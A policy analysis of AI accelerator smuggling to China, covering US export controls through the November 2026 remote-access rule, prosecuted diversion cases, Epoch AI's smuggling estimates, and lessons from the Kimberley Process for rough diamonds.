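# Detecting and deterring the smuggling of AI accelerators: lessons from diamonds, nuclear material and customs

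## AI accelerators and the rules on exporting them

AI accelerators are processors built for the arithmetic behind artificial intelligence, mainly multiplying very large tables of numbers. The best known are the H100, the H200 and the newer B200, all designed by the American company Nvidia. The United States has restricted their export to China since October 2022, and smugglers have since brought many there through third countries. Governments have faced similar problems with other small, expensive goods. Diamond-trading states certify parcels of rough stones, nuclear inspectors keep accounts of uranium and plutonium, and customs services compare what one country reports sending with what another reports receiving. How well any of these methods would suit accelerators depends on the physical form of an accelerator, who handles it on the way to a data centre, and what US law requires of those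 people.

### The accelerator and the server

An AI accelerator has thousands of simple arithmetic units that work at once, supplied with data by stacks of very fast memory, whereas an ordinary processor quickly runs varied instructions a few at a time. Training a large AI model can take thousands of accelerators running together for weeks, so they are usually traded in servers. Each server is a metal chassis with eight accelerators on one board, plus ordinary processors, network cards, fans and power supplies. Because accelerators differ in speed, analysts measure capacity in H100-equivalents, where one equals the computing power of a single H100 accelerator.

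Nvidia's own eight-H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, and buyers have paid around $300,000 for machines of this type, or roughly $2,300 a kilogram. Gold, at the late-2025 price of a little over $4,000 a troy ounce, cost about $130,000 a kilogram, more than fifty times as much. Rough diamonds average about $100 a carat, or $500,000 a kilogram. Uranium concentrate for reactor fuel has sold for $150 to $180 a kilogram, while weapons-grade uranium and plutonium have no lawful market price. These figures are approximate, and server prices vary with supply, but the ranking would hold even if any one figure were off by half.

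A server is therefore hard to smuggle. At 130 kilograms, it travels as air freight, on a pallet with a waybill, so whoever diverts it has to lie in the paperwork. A single accelerator is easier to hide. The H100 also comes as a plug-in card that fits in a suitcase, weighs a little over a kilogram and has sold for something like $25,000 to $30,000, a fifth or a sixth of the price of gold by weight. Nvidia's newer rack systems are harder to hide, with 72 accelerators in one liquid-cooled cabinet weighing more than a tonne.

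### From the factory to the data centre

TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, makes Nvidia's H200 accelerator in Taiwan, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). TSMC has production records for the chip itself, and Nvidia has records of the finished product's serial number and first buyer. That buyer is often a company that assembles servers and knows which accelerators went into which chassis. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) names Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE as the main server builders.

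Some data-centre operators buy directly from Nvidia or the builder. Others buy through distributors, the most prominent of which are TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. Distributors rarely sell to the final customer, selling instead to resellers, which are numerous, mostly small and spread around the world. Each firm in this chain has invoices for what it bought and sold, but normally can't see any further up or down the chain.

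Transport produces a separate set of records. Before goods leave the United States, the exporter or its freight forwarder must file the shipment's details in the government's Automated Export System, which returns a transaction number as proof. Avellar and Grunewald note that the Census Bureau, Customs and Border Protection, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can all read these filings. BIS is the Commerce Department agency that licenses and polices exports of civilian goods with military uses. The carrier keeps the waybill and tracking data, and the receiving warehouse keeps a log of what arrived. But a server assembled in Taiwan and sold to Singapore may never enter the United States, in which case there is no US export filing to check.

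Data-centre operators have inventories of their racks, but BIS seldom sees them. Licence applications and export filings list quantities and buyers, so the agency can estimate cumulative shipments but knows little about which chips are in a given building today. Its general record-keeping rule does not cover inventory logs. Only operators with Data Center Validated End User status must keep such logs and report to BIS twice a year. Serial numbers are therefore available at almost every step of the supply chain, but no one links these records. Avellar and Grunewald consider it infeasible to follow the full trail of every chip, given the number of intermediaries and jurisdictions, and recommend tracing a random sample.

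### Export controls from 2022 to 2026

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations, under which the need for a licence depends on the item, its destination, who will use it and for what. The regulations cover exports, re-exports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and in-country transfers, in which an item changes hands without crossing a border. Diversion means moving a controlled item to a place, user or use that its authorization does not cover. Transshipment, the passage of goods through a third country on the way to their final destination, is lawful in itself but often used to hide diversion.

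US export rules still apply after the goods leave the country. Avellar and Grunewald quote US government guidance that "the law follows the goods". A reseller in Kuala Lumpur who sends an H100 to a forbidden buyer breaks American law just as an exporter in California would. BIS can fine such a reseller on its own authority, but arresting one requires an indictment and usually an extradition. Nvidia and the server builders are liable for a later diversion only if they had "knowledge" of it. Accelerators made abroad come under the same regulations through the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain foreign-made goods derived from American technology.

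BIS issued the original controls on 7 October 2022 and tightened them a year later. It has said they aim to restrict China's ability to buy or make advanced computing chips. The revision, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), took effect on 17 November 2023. It rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

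The 2023 rules also depended on who owned a buyer, not just where it was located. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, a licence has been required since November 2023 for any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country in "Country Group D:5", the list of states under a US arms embargo, which includes China. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore has needed a licence ever since, but a Singaporean or Malaysian reseller with no Chinese parent did not need one under the 2023 rules.

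In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to close that gap with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with a quota for each country. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the standard quota as 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 high-end accelerators. A country could double its quota by giving the US government certain assurances. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. For the next eighteen months a trader in much of South-East Asia could buy the most advanced American accelerators without a licence.

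### Licensed sales of the H200 to China

After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 BIS began to review applications case by case. Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), only chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth qualify, which includes the H200 but not the B200. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers receive. The exporter must show that the sales will not take factory capacity away from American orders, and the Chinese recipient must screen its own customers so that unauthorized parties cannot use the chips remotely. On their way from Taiwan, the chips pass through the United States, which charges a 25% tariff on them.

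In February 2026 David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told a House committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg Law, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). By then the delay came increasingly from Beijing, which wants Chinese firms to depend less on American technology. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. The US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, and each had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

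Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, put licensed sales of this chip family to China at $2.4 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October, then told investors on 17 November that shipments had stopped. Reuters reported, in an article carried by AsiaOne, that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. That is twelve times the quota that the Diffusion Rule would have given a typical country. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so under those rules the chips are already in China.

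The licensed trade makes smuggling harder to estimate. An H200 in a Chinese data centre may now be there legally, and an investigator needs its serial number and licence history to tell whether it was smuggled. A B200 there is still much stronger evidence of smuggling.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, on 19 November, while BIS collects comments until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Following an executive order, the rule uses "super intelligence" wherever earlier rules used "artificial intelligence".

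The change that most directly affects hardware smuggling is a licence requirement for advanced accelerators going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS describes as presenting a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the transaction is reported. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the exporter, re-exporter or transferor must report it. These reports will matter a great deal because the exemption gives smugglers a reason to set up, buy or impersonate an American company. An American cloud company can still fill a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a local competitor has to apply for one.

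The rule also covers accelerators that companies use remotely. In 2009 BIS issued an opinion that renting out computing power over a network was not an export, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore lawfully rent chips in a third country's data centre that it could not lawfully buy. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced accelerators, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS reviews the applications case by case.

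"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. At 15,800 TPP per chip, that is about 760 H100s, or 95 servers, which would cost somewhat under $30 million. According to Morrison Foerster, the count covers a single data centre or several "linked" ones, meaning facilities that share resources and workloads as a unified whole. The control also applies when an operator takes on such customers after the original purchase, whether or not that operator was party to the sale. It still applies if the chips are built into a foreign-made product, because the usual exemption for goods with only a small share of American content does not. Operators that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The requirement does not cover commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products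 or posts for users of shops and social networks.

A Chinese developer that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators would seem to stay under the threshold at every site, although training one large model across unconnected sites is hard. The control may also shift some demand back to smuggled hardware, because renting abroad was the lawful alternative.

The rule also requires chip factories and packaging firms to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled accelerators unless the customer can show otherwise. BIS has cut the number of ways designers in countries subject to licensing can show this. The rule formally repeals the older Diffusion Rule as well.

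BIS also warned governments that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and will consider import restrictions against them, new licence requirements on their chip purchases, or a lower standing in the US export control system. Foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion may face temporary export bans or be placed on the Entity List, which names foreign parties to whom US exporters may not ship controlled goods without a licence. The threat to governments matters because most diversion takes place where American agents have no powers. But BIS has not defined what counts as tolerating evasion, and a government can pass laws and open investigations without finding many chips.

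The day after the announcement, Singapore called itself a "trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their association with the country to break other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament on 1 December that his government would accept American conditions on American companies but reject similar ones on Chinese or other foreign investors. The condition he accepted, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), was that chips made in Malaysia by American firms go only to the United States. BIS's summary of the November rule covers accelerators going into Malaysia and contains no such condition. Anwar seems to have had the wider trade talks in mind, and it is unclear from his answer how far Malaysia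 will help to enforce the new licences.

### What kind of good an accelerator is

An export licence relies on a promise about where an item will go, and checking that promise requires a way to track the item. The item's physical and commercial properties determine which tracking methods can work. A register of serial numbers works only if each item carries a number and there are few enough producers to enter every item at the start. Border detectors need goods that give off a signal. A good that needs electricity and a network connection to be useful can, in principle, respond to a location check, which a diamond cannot. Inspectors have to account for freely divisible goods by weight, and small thefts can add up. How long a control has to hold depends on how quickly the good becomes obsolete; Washington began licensing the H200 for China about two years after Nvidia first shipped it.

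| Property | AI accelerators | Rough diamonds | Nuclear material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of producers | A handful of designers; TSMC makes most of the advanced chips | A few large mining companies and very many artisanal diggers | A limited number of plants, mostly state-owned or under state licence |
| Unique identity | Serial number on the casing, which a forger can copy; in recent models also a cryptographic key inside the chip | None on the natural stone | Numbers on fuel assemblies and sealed containers; none on powders and liquids, though their isotopes give clues to origin |
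| Detectable emissions | None in transit; heat and heavy power use in operation | None | Gamma rays and neutrons, weak from highly enriched uranium and easier to hide behind shielding |
| Need for power and a network | Both: about 10 kilowatts for an eight-H100 server, and fast links between servers for large training runs | None | None |
| Divisibility | A server splits into eight working accelerators; an accelerator does not split further | Dealers mix and divide parcels freely; cutting transforms the stone | Divisible down to grams, which a thief can accumulate |
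| Speed of obsolescence | A few years | None | Effectively none: half-lives of 24,000 years for plutonium-239 and 700 million for uranium-235 |

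## How accelerators reach forbidden buyers, and how many do

Smugglers of AI accelerators have relied mostly on false documents. In the cases prosecutors have published since 2025, a company with no visible tie to China bought the hardware and named an end user (the organisation that finally holds and uses it) that could lawfully receive it. The goods then went on to China, usually through a third country. Few defendants have pleaded guilty, so most of the detail is still allegation. Researchers also use these indictments to estimate the total amount smuggled, so their estimates rest partly on allegations.

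### Front companies and false end users

The Houston case rests on the firmest evidence, because its main defendant admitted the scheme. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, using shipping papers that misdescribed the goods and the recipients. They received more than $50 million by wire from China. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the research institute Epoch AI, lists 1,776 H100s for this scheme, the number that reached China according to the plea deal. At $25,000 to $30,000 apiece, they would be worth around $50 million, so confirmed deliveries may be only a third of the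 $160 million.

The same investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, led to charges against two other men, who were in custody when the department announced the case in December 2025. Prosecutors allege that straw purchasers, who buy on behalf of a hidden buyer, told sellers that the chips were for American customers or for countries that needed no licence. Workers in US warehouses then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "Sandkyan", and the chips were allegedly shipped as generic computer parts. Relabelling defeats any check that relies on the casing, but not a check of the cryptographic key inside a recent chip.

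Prosecutors allege in the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) that four people used Janford Realtor, a Tampa front company that despite its name never took part in a property deal, to buy accelerators and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The group found customers in China first and then ordered through Janford and a second American company, according to Fortune's (2025) report on the indictment. One defendant's electronics firm in Alabama allegedly supplied the chips. About 400 A100s, the generation before the H100, reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. Agents stopped two later exports, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and one of 50 separate H200s.

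The owner of EarthMade Computer, a Californian technology company, is charged with using the same method at a much larger scale. Prosecutors allege in the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) that he used false paperwork and third countries to move more than $300 million worth of servers, and the FBI alleges that the Chinese government was the buyer. The indictment covers 2023 and 2024, and the route ran through Malaysia and Singapore, according to Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026). Two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million in ten months of 2024. Shipping companies normally carry servers rather than buy them, so payments of that size might have alerted a bank.

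A document check at the American border would probably have missed these shipments. Prosecutors say that exports to Malaysia and Singapore needed no licence at the time, and the papers looked valid when the goods left, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). The November 2026 rule now requires a licence for both countries, which gives BIS a chance to question the end user before the sale, though an applicant can lie to a licensing officer as well as to a seller.

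### The Taiwanese indictment

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300, a chip similar to the B200. The defendants include an Nvidia manager and two people who worked for Super Micro, which built the servers. Some reports count eight defendants, because eight face charges of forgery and breach of trust while the ninth allegedly siphoned money from a distributor (Stan, 2026, *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China*).

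The controls that the group allegedly evaded were stricter than those in the American cases. Anyone buying more than eight such servers had to accept an on-site check by company staff (AP, *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China*, 2026). The buyers allegedly obtained purchase approval through a firm called Flying Tiger Technology and forged documents to persuade Nvidia and Super Micro that the machines would go into Taiwanese data centres (何, *輝達高階經理與美超微員工涉走私AI伺服器至中國 台灣檢方起訴九人*, 2026). Prosecutors call the Nvidia manager the "key figure" who authorised the release of the chips, which would mean that someone inside the control system helped to defeat it.

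AP reports that of the 74 servers that reached China, 50 went through Indonesia, eight went through Japan and then Hong Kong, and 16 went directly. Customs officers stopped the other 56, which the exporters had declared for Japan. Prosecutors put the illegal profit at more than NT$600 million, according to 王 (2026), in *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴*. That is about NT$8 million, or roughly $250,000, for each server delivered, which is close to the $280,000 or so that EarthMade's owner allegedly paid per server for an order of 27 older machines.

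### Purchases on the Chinese side

C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. They paid $1.7 million, or about $30,000 a chip. They bought the chips from companies without recognised credentials, as part of much larger contracts. Most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry. The chips can't have been licensed H200s, because the first licensed deliveries came in August 2026.

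Fifty-six chips would fill seven servers. C4ADS says its count almost certainly understates the trade, because it covers six months and includes only chips named in the documents. Searching purchasing records is still a useful way to find smuggled chips. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so a university has little reason to keep them out of its records. C4ADS also traced diverted shipments in South-East Asian trade data.

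### How the cases came to light

Published records are patchy about what first alerted investigators, but they do show several different methods at work.

| Case | What allegedly reached China | Legal position | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Houston | 1,776 H100s | Guilty pleas by Hsu and his company, October 2025 | Announcement gives no trigger; agents detained and seized goods |
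| Janford Realtor, Tampa | 400 A100s | Charges against four people, November 2025 | Announcement gives no trigger; agents stopped the last two exports |
| False Thai end users | Nothing | Criminal complaint against three people, March 2026 | Nvidia and Super Micro tipped off the authorities |
| EarthMade, California | Servers worth over $300 million | Indictment of the owner, September 2026 | FBI investigation, with help from unnamed private firms |
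| Keelung, Taiwan | 74 B300 servers | Indictment of nine people, August 2026 | Customs officers noticed irregularities; Super Micro says it cooperated |
| Chinese universities | At least 56 chips | No charges | C4ADS's search of Chinese government records |

The Thai case is the clearest success for sellers' own checks. In October 2023, three business partners allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million, including 600 with restricted chips, and named Thai companies as the end users. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that one supplier's compliance controls stopped the order and that a second attempt to buy 500 servers also failed. The Daily Signal, citing the complaint, reported that Nvidia and Super Micro had alerted federal law enforcement. In Taiwan, by contrast, employees who knew the two companies' controls well allegedly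 helped the smugglers. Sellers' checks therefore depend heavily on the honesty of the staff who approve large orders, and those staff or their employers may earn more if the sale goes through.

Customs officers in Taiwan stopped 56 of 130 servers after the other 74 had gone. Neither prosecutors nor customs have explained publicly what looked irregular, so it is hard to say whether officers elsewhere could do the same.

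Journalists supplied much of the remaining evidence. Reporters for the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times found Chinese dealers willing to discuss their stock, and several schemes in Epoch AI's list have no associated court case. Such reporting can show that a trade exists, but it rarely identifies a shipment in time to stop it.

The criminal cases are slow. About two and a half years passed between the Thai order and the complaint, and EarthMade's alleged exports ended nearly two years before the arrest. Accelerators become outdated in a few years, so buyers have often had much of the use of the hardware by the time anyone is prosecuted. Courts may also reject some of the evidence. By December 2026, the five main American prosecutions had 14 defendants and several guilty pleas, but one ruling had excluded key evidence, according to EconoTimes.

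### Epoch AI's estimate from diverted chips

According to a letter from Senator Cotton's office (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, has said that officials catch significant smuggling but fear it is "just the tip of the iceberg". Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been physically smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That central estimate is about a third of all the AI computing capacity in China. At the upper end of the interval, smuggled chips would make up most of it.

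Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways, by counting the chips that leave the legitimate supply chain and by counting the chips on sale in China. The two totals should be roughly equal, because every smuggled chip has to leave that supply chain and then reach a buyer. For each count, Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for every uncertain input and records the spread of the results.

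The diversion count starts with a list of published allegations from 2024 and 2025, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two entries make up nearly 90% of that capacity. One is the Super Micro case, in which prosecutors allege that company insiders diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers. The other is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose data centres seem to hold far fewer chips than it imported. The rest of the list, including the Houston and Tampa cases, totals about 28,000 H100-equivalents.

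Epoch AI then discounts the list for doubtful claims. It assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, and that between zero and 50,000 of the Megaspeed chips did. It also applies a general accuracy rate of about 80%. It then divides the remaining total by the detection rate, the share of all diversion that has become public. The median estimate is about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

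The detection rate has more influence on the answer than any other input. A median of 530,000 at a rate of 25% implies a discounted list of about 132,000. If that list stays fixed while the rate changes, the total moves as follows:

| Share of diversion detected | Implied total, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 530,000 |
| 60% | 220,000 |
| 80% | 165,000 |

Epoch AI gives two versions of this input. The main text has a median of 25% and a 90% interval of 10% to 80%, while a footnote has a median of 24.5% and an interval of 10% to 60%. The model probably uses the footnote's figures. Epoch AI uses lognormal distributions for other inputs, and the median of a lognormal distribution is the geometric mean of the interval's two ends. That gives 24.5% for the footnote's interval (√(0.10 × 0.60) = 0.245) but 28% for the main text's. The discrepancy affects only the low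 end of the estimate, as the table shows, because the high end comes from the 10% figure that both versions share.

The evidence for any of these rates is thin. Epoch AI used tax evasion and corporate fraud as reference points, citing detection rates of 25% and 33%. It argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes that person's earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but a single rate is a poor fit for a list in which two cases dominate. At a rate of 25%, undiscovered schemes would have three times the combined volume of all the known ones. Investigators are probably more likely to find very large schemes, which involve more staff, invoices and freight. If so, the true total would be lower than the model's estimate.

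The EarthMade case points the other way. The alleged exports took place in 2023 and 2024, but the list Epoch AI published in April 2026 does not include them. At the price of the 27-server order, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, or some 8,500 accelerators if each held eight. Adding these would raise the list's total, excluding its two largest cases, by around 30%. Evidently a good deal of smuggling had gone unnoticed, at least among medium-sized schemes.

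### Epoch AI's estimate from resale

The resale count is the number of Chinese dealers multiplied by the number of chips each sells. Dealers there can advertise openly, so journalists have been able to count them. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips, and spoke to 11. One dealer described orders of 200 or 300 chips, and another described a single order of 2,000.

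For 2024, Epoch AI assumes there were between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the geometric means of the two ranges, about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips, gives roughly 120,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such dealers and that end users arrange the rest themselves, which raises the total to about 145,000. The simulated totals are higher because a few very large dealers raise the average well above the geometric mean.

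The estimated number of dealers in 2025 has a wider range, 20 to 200, because reporters published fewer counts. Epoch AI also allows for much larger dealers between April and July, when the US restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The Financial Times reported that smugglers sold more than $1 billion worth of chips in those months, nearly $400 million of it through one company. The resale estimate for both years combined has a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

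This method doesn't require a detection rate, but its weak point is the estimate of a typical dealer's sales volume. The upper figure is almost 60 times the lower one and comes from a handful of interviews with people who had an interest in sounding well supplied. The method could also count a chip twice if it passed from one dealer to another.

Epoch AI's final figure is a weighted average of the simulated results from the two counts, with more weight on diversion. Averaging narrows the interval, which is justified only to the extent that the two counts' errors are independent. They are partly independent, but the Financial Times's servers may include some from the Super Micro case, and both counts draw on press reports. Epoch AI also calls it almost certain that more than 300,000 H100-equivalents reached China. The combined interval, which starts at 290,000, roughly supports this, but the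 diversion count alone does not. If the diversion results are close to lognormal, about a fifth of them fall below 300,000.

### Other estimates

Epoch AI compares its results with two earlier estimates. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put smuggling in 2024 at 140,000 chips, with a 90% interval of 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, extended their work into 2025.

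| H100-equivalents, median and 90% interval | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Total to the end of 2025 | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

About half of the gap between the totals comes from the number of chips and half from their type. Epoch AI's estimate is 23% higher than the two earlier ones combined in number of chips and 47% higher in computing capacity. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that 83% of the chips were H100s or H200s, against about 67% for CNAS, with older A100s making up the rest. For 2025, it assumes that roughly half were B200s or B300s, each of which it counts as about two and a half H100s.

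The three estimates agree more closely than they would if they were independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI's resale count borrows the CNAS ranges for dealers and sales. Only the diversion count uses substantially different evidence. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* offers another check for a single route.

More recent claims are higher. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published in December, cited data from the writers' firm, SemiAnalysis, showing that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. At about 10 kilowatts for an eight-H100 server, that is some 1.2 million H100s, and more H100-equivalents if many of the chips are newer and more efficient. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converted the same figure into a larger number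 of chips. The SemiAnalysis total also includes most of 2026, so it and Epoch AI's median for the end of 2025 could both be right.

Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing capacity. This estimate includes chips Chinese companies rented abroad, which was generally legal until the November rule, so it can't be compared directly with the smuggling figures.

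## Certificates that travel with the goods: the Kimberley Process

In nearly all of these cases, the smugglers relied mainly on a document that named a harmless end user. For more than twenty years, governments have tried to use documents to control another small, valuable good, rough (uncut and unpolished) diamonds. Under the Kimberley Process, they issue a certificate for every shipment of rough diamonds that leaves their country and refuse any shipment that arrives without one. They wanted to stop rebel armies in Angola, Sierra Leone and elsewhere from paying for their wars with diamonds.

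### How the scheme works

African diamond-producing countries began talks on the scheme in Kimberley, South Africa, in May 2000. Governments agreed it in November 2002, with diamond companies and campaign groups taking part, and launched it in January 2003. It isn't a treaty, so each participant has to write the rules into its own law. The EU did so through *Council Regulation (EC) No 2368/2002* (Council of the European Union, 2002), which also reprints the scheme's core document. That document defines conflict diamonds as rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use to finance wars against legitimate governments, so diamonds that pay for a government's own violence fall outside the definition.

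An exporter takes the stones to a government office, which should check them, seal them in a tamper-resistant container and validate a numbered certificate. The certificate lists the exporter, the importer, the number of parcels, their weight and value, and the dates of issue and expiry. When the container arrives, an office in the importing country checks the seal and the certificate and confirms receipt to the exporting office. EU officials may open every container or use a risk analysis to choose which to open.

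The certificates are hard to forge. An EU certificate has fluorescent fibres, raised ink and a second serial number that shows only under ultraviolet light, and it lapses if not used within two months. The core document also recommends that the exporting office email the shipment's details to the importing office, so that a forged certificate would arrive without a matching message.

The information about origin is much weaker. The certificate has to name the country where the stones were mined only if they all came from one country. A parcel "of mixed origin" needs no such entry. An EU trader who belongs to a listed diamond organisation can also prove that stones entered the EU lawfully by signing a declaration that they did. The government's certificate then relies on the applicant's own statement.

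Participants may not trade rough diamonds with countries outside the scheme. Almost every country that mines or trades diamonds is a member, so a country that loses its membership loses nearly all its legal market. Participants also publish trade figures every quarter and production figures every six months, which should expose a country that exports more than it could have mined or bought. A group of participants can review another's controls, but only with that country's consent, and the report goes on a restricted part of the scheme's website. Decisions require consensus, so any participant can block a change to the rules.

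The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, examined the draft scheme before its launch and concluded in *International Trade* (2002) that it lacked the controls to give reasonable assurance of success. Controls between the mine and the first export were only "recommended", and once the stones had entered a trading country the industry would police itself. The State Department accepted that the scheme needed improvement but did not think this was possible before the launch. Its position had some merit, because a stricter scheme would probably have had fewer members, and the trade ban only works if nearly everyone joins.

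US controls were also loose. A later GAO report, *Conflict Diamonds* (2006), found that US authorities did not regularly inspect imports or exports of rough diamonds, according to Global Witness, a campaign group that investigates the links between natural resources and war.

### The removal of Congo-Brazzaville

The scheme's clearest success came eighteen months after it started. The Republic of Congo (Congo-Brazzaville), the much smaller neighbour of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), had joined in 2003. According to Global Witness's July 2004 press release *Kimberley Process gets some teeth*, it qualified because it had passed the right regulations, and nobody had assessed whether it enforced them.

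A review team led by South Africa visited Congo-Brazzaville from 31 May to 4 June 2004, with the government's consent. *Congo Suspended From World* (Balint-Kurti, 2004) reported the team's confidential findings. The country was exporting about 5.2 million carats a year, roughly 100 times its estimated production, and had reported no imports that could explain the difference. Its officials had declared gem-quality stones in Switzerland at an average of 98 cents a carat, when the market price of rough was $75.90. The team concluded that smugglers had brought in virtually all of the stones from neighbouring countries. On 9 July, the Kimberley Process's Canadian chair announced that the country had been removed from the scheme. The Congolese government called the decision arbitrary.

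The reviewers needed only rough estimates of two numbers. Africa Confidential's *Caught out* (2004) put production at about 50,000 carats, but the case would have been just as strong at 200,000. The same comparison would not have exposed a country that mined five million carats and added half a million smuggled ones, because nobody knows the output of thousands of scattered diggers to within ten per cent. Global Witness's *Loopholes in the Kimberley Process* concluded that the scheme's statistics could not consistently expose leaks, and recommended regular checks against outside sources such as UN trade data.

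Congo-Brazzaville's diamonds still sold abroad after its expulsion. Global Witness (2005) found Lebanese customs data that recorded $156 million of rough diamonds from the country. Lebanon was also outside the scheme, and trade between two non-participants was legal. Even so, the pressure seems to have worked. Congo-Brazzaville tightened its controls and had rejoined the scheme by the end of 2007 (Diamond World, *Republic of Congo readmitted into KP*). In 2025 it reported production of 1,128 carats (Kimberley Process, *Global Summary*).

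### Smuggling through the neighbours

Expelling or embargoing a country works less well when its diggers keep working and its neighbours are members of the Kimberley Process. The UN banned diamond exports from Côte d'Ivoire in 2005, while rebels held the north. Global Witness's *The Truth About Diamonds* (2006) cited a UN finding that up to $23 million worth of these stones was entering the legitimate trade through Mali and through Ghana, where officials certified them as conflict-free, presumably on genuine certificates.

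The UN lifted the ban in 2014. Côte d'Ivoire's official production for 2025 was 568 carats, worth $13,482. The deposits may have become less productive, but it seems more likely that diggers still sell most of their stones outside official channels. Ghana, which will chair the scheme in 2027, also has an odd entry for 2025, with exactly 200,400 carats in the first half of the year and zero in the second. That looks like an estimate followed by a missing return.

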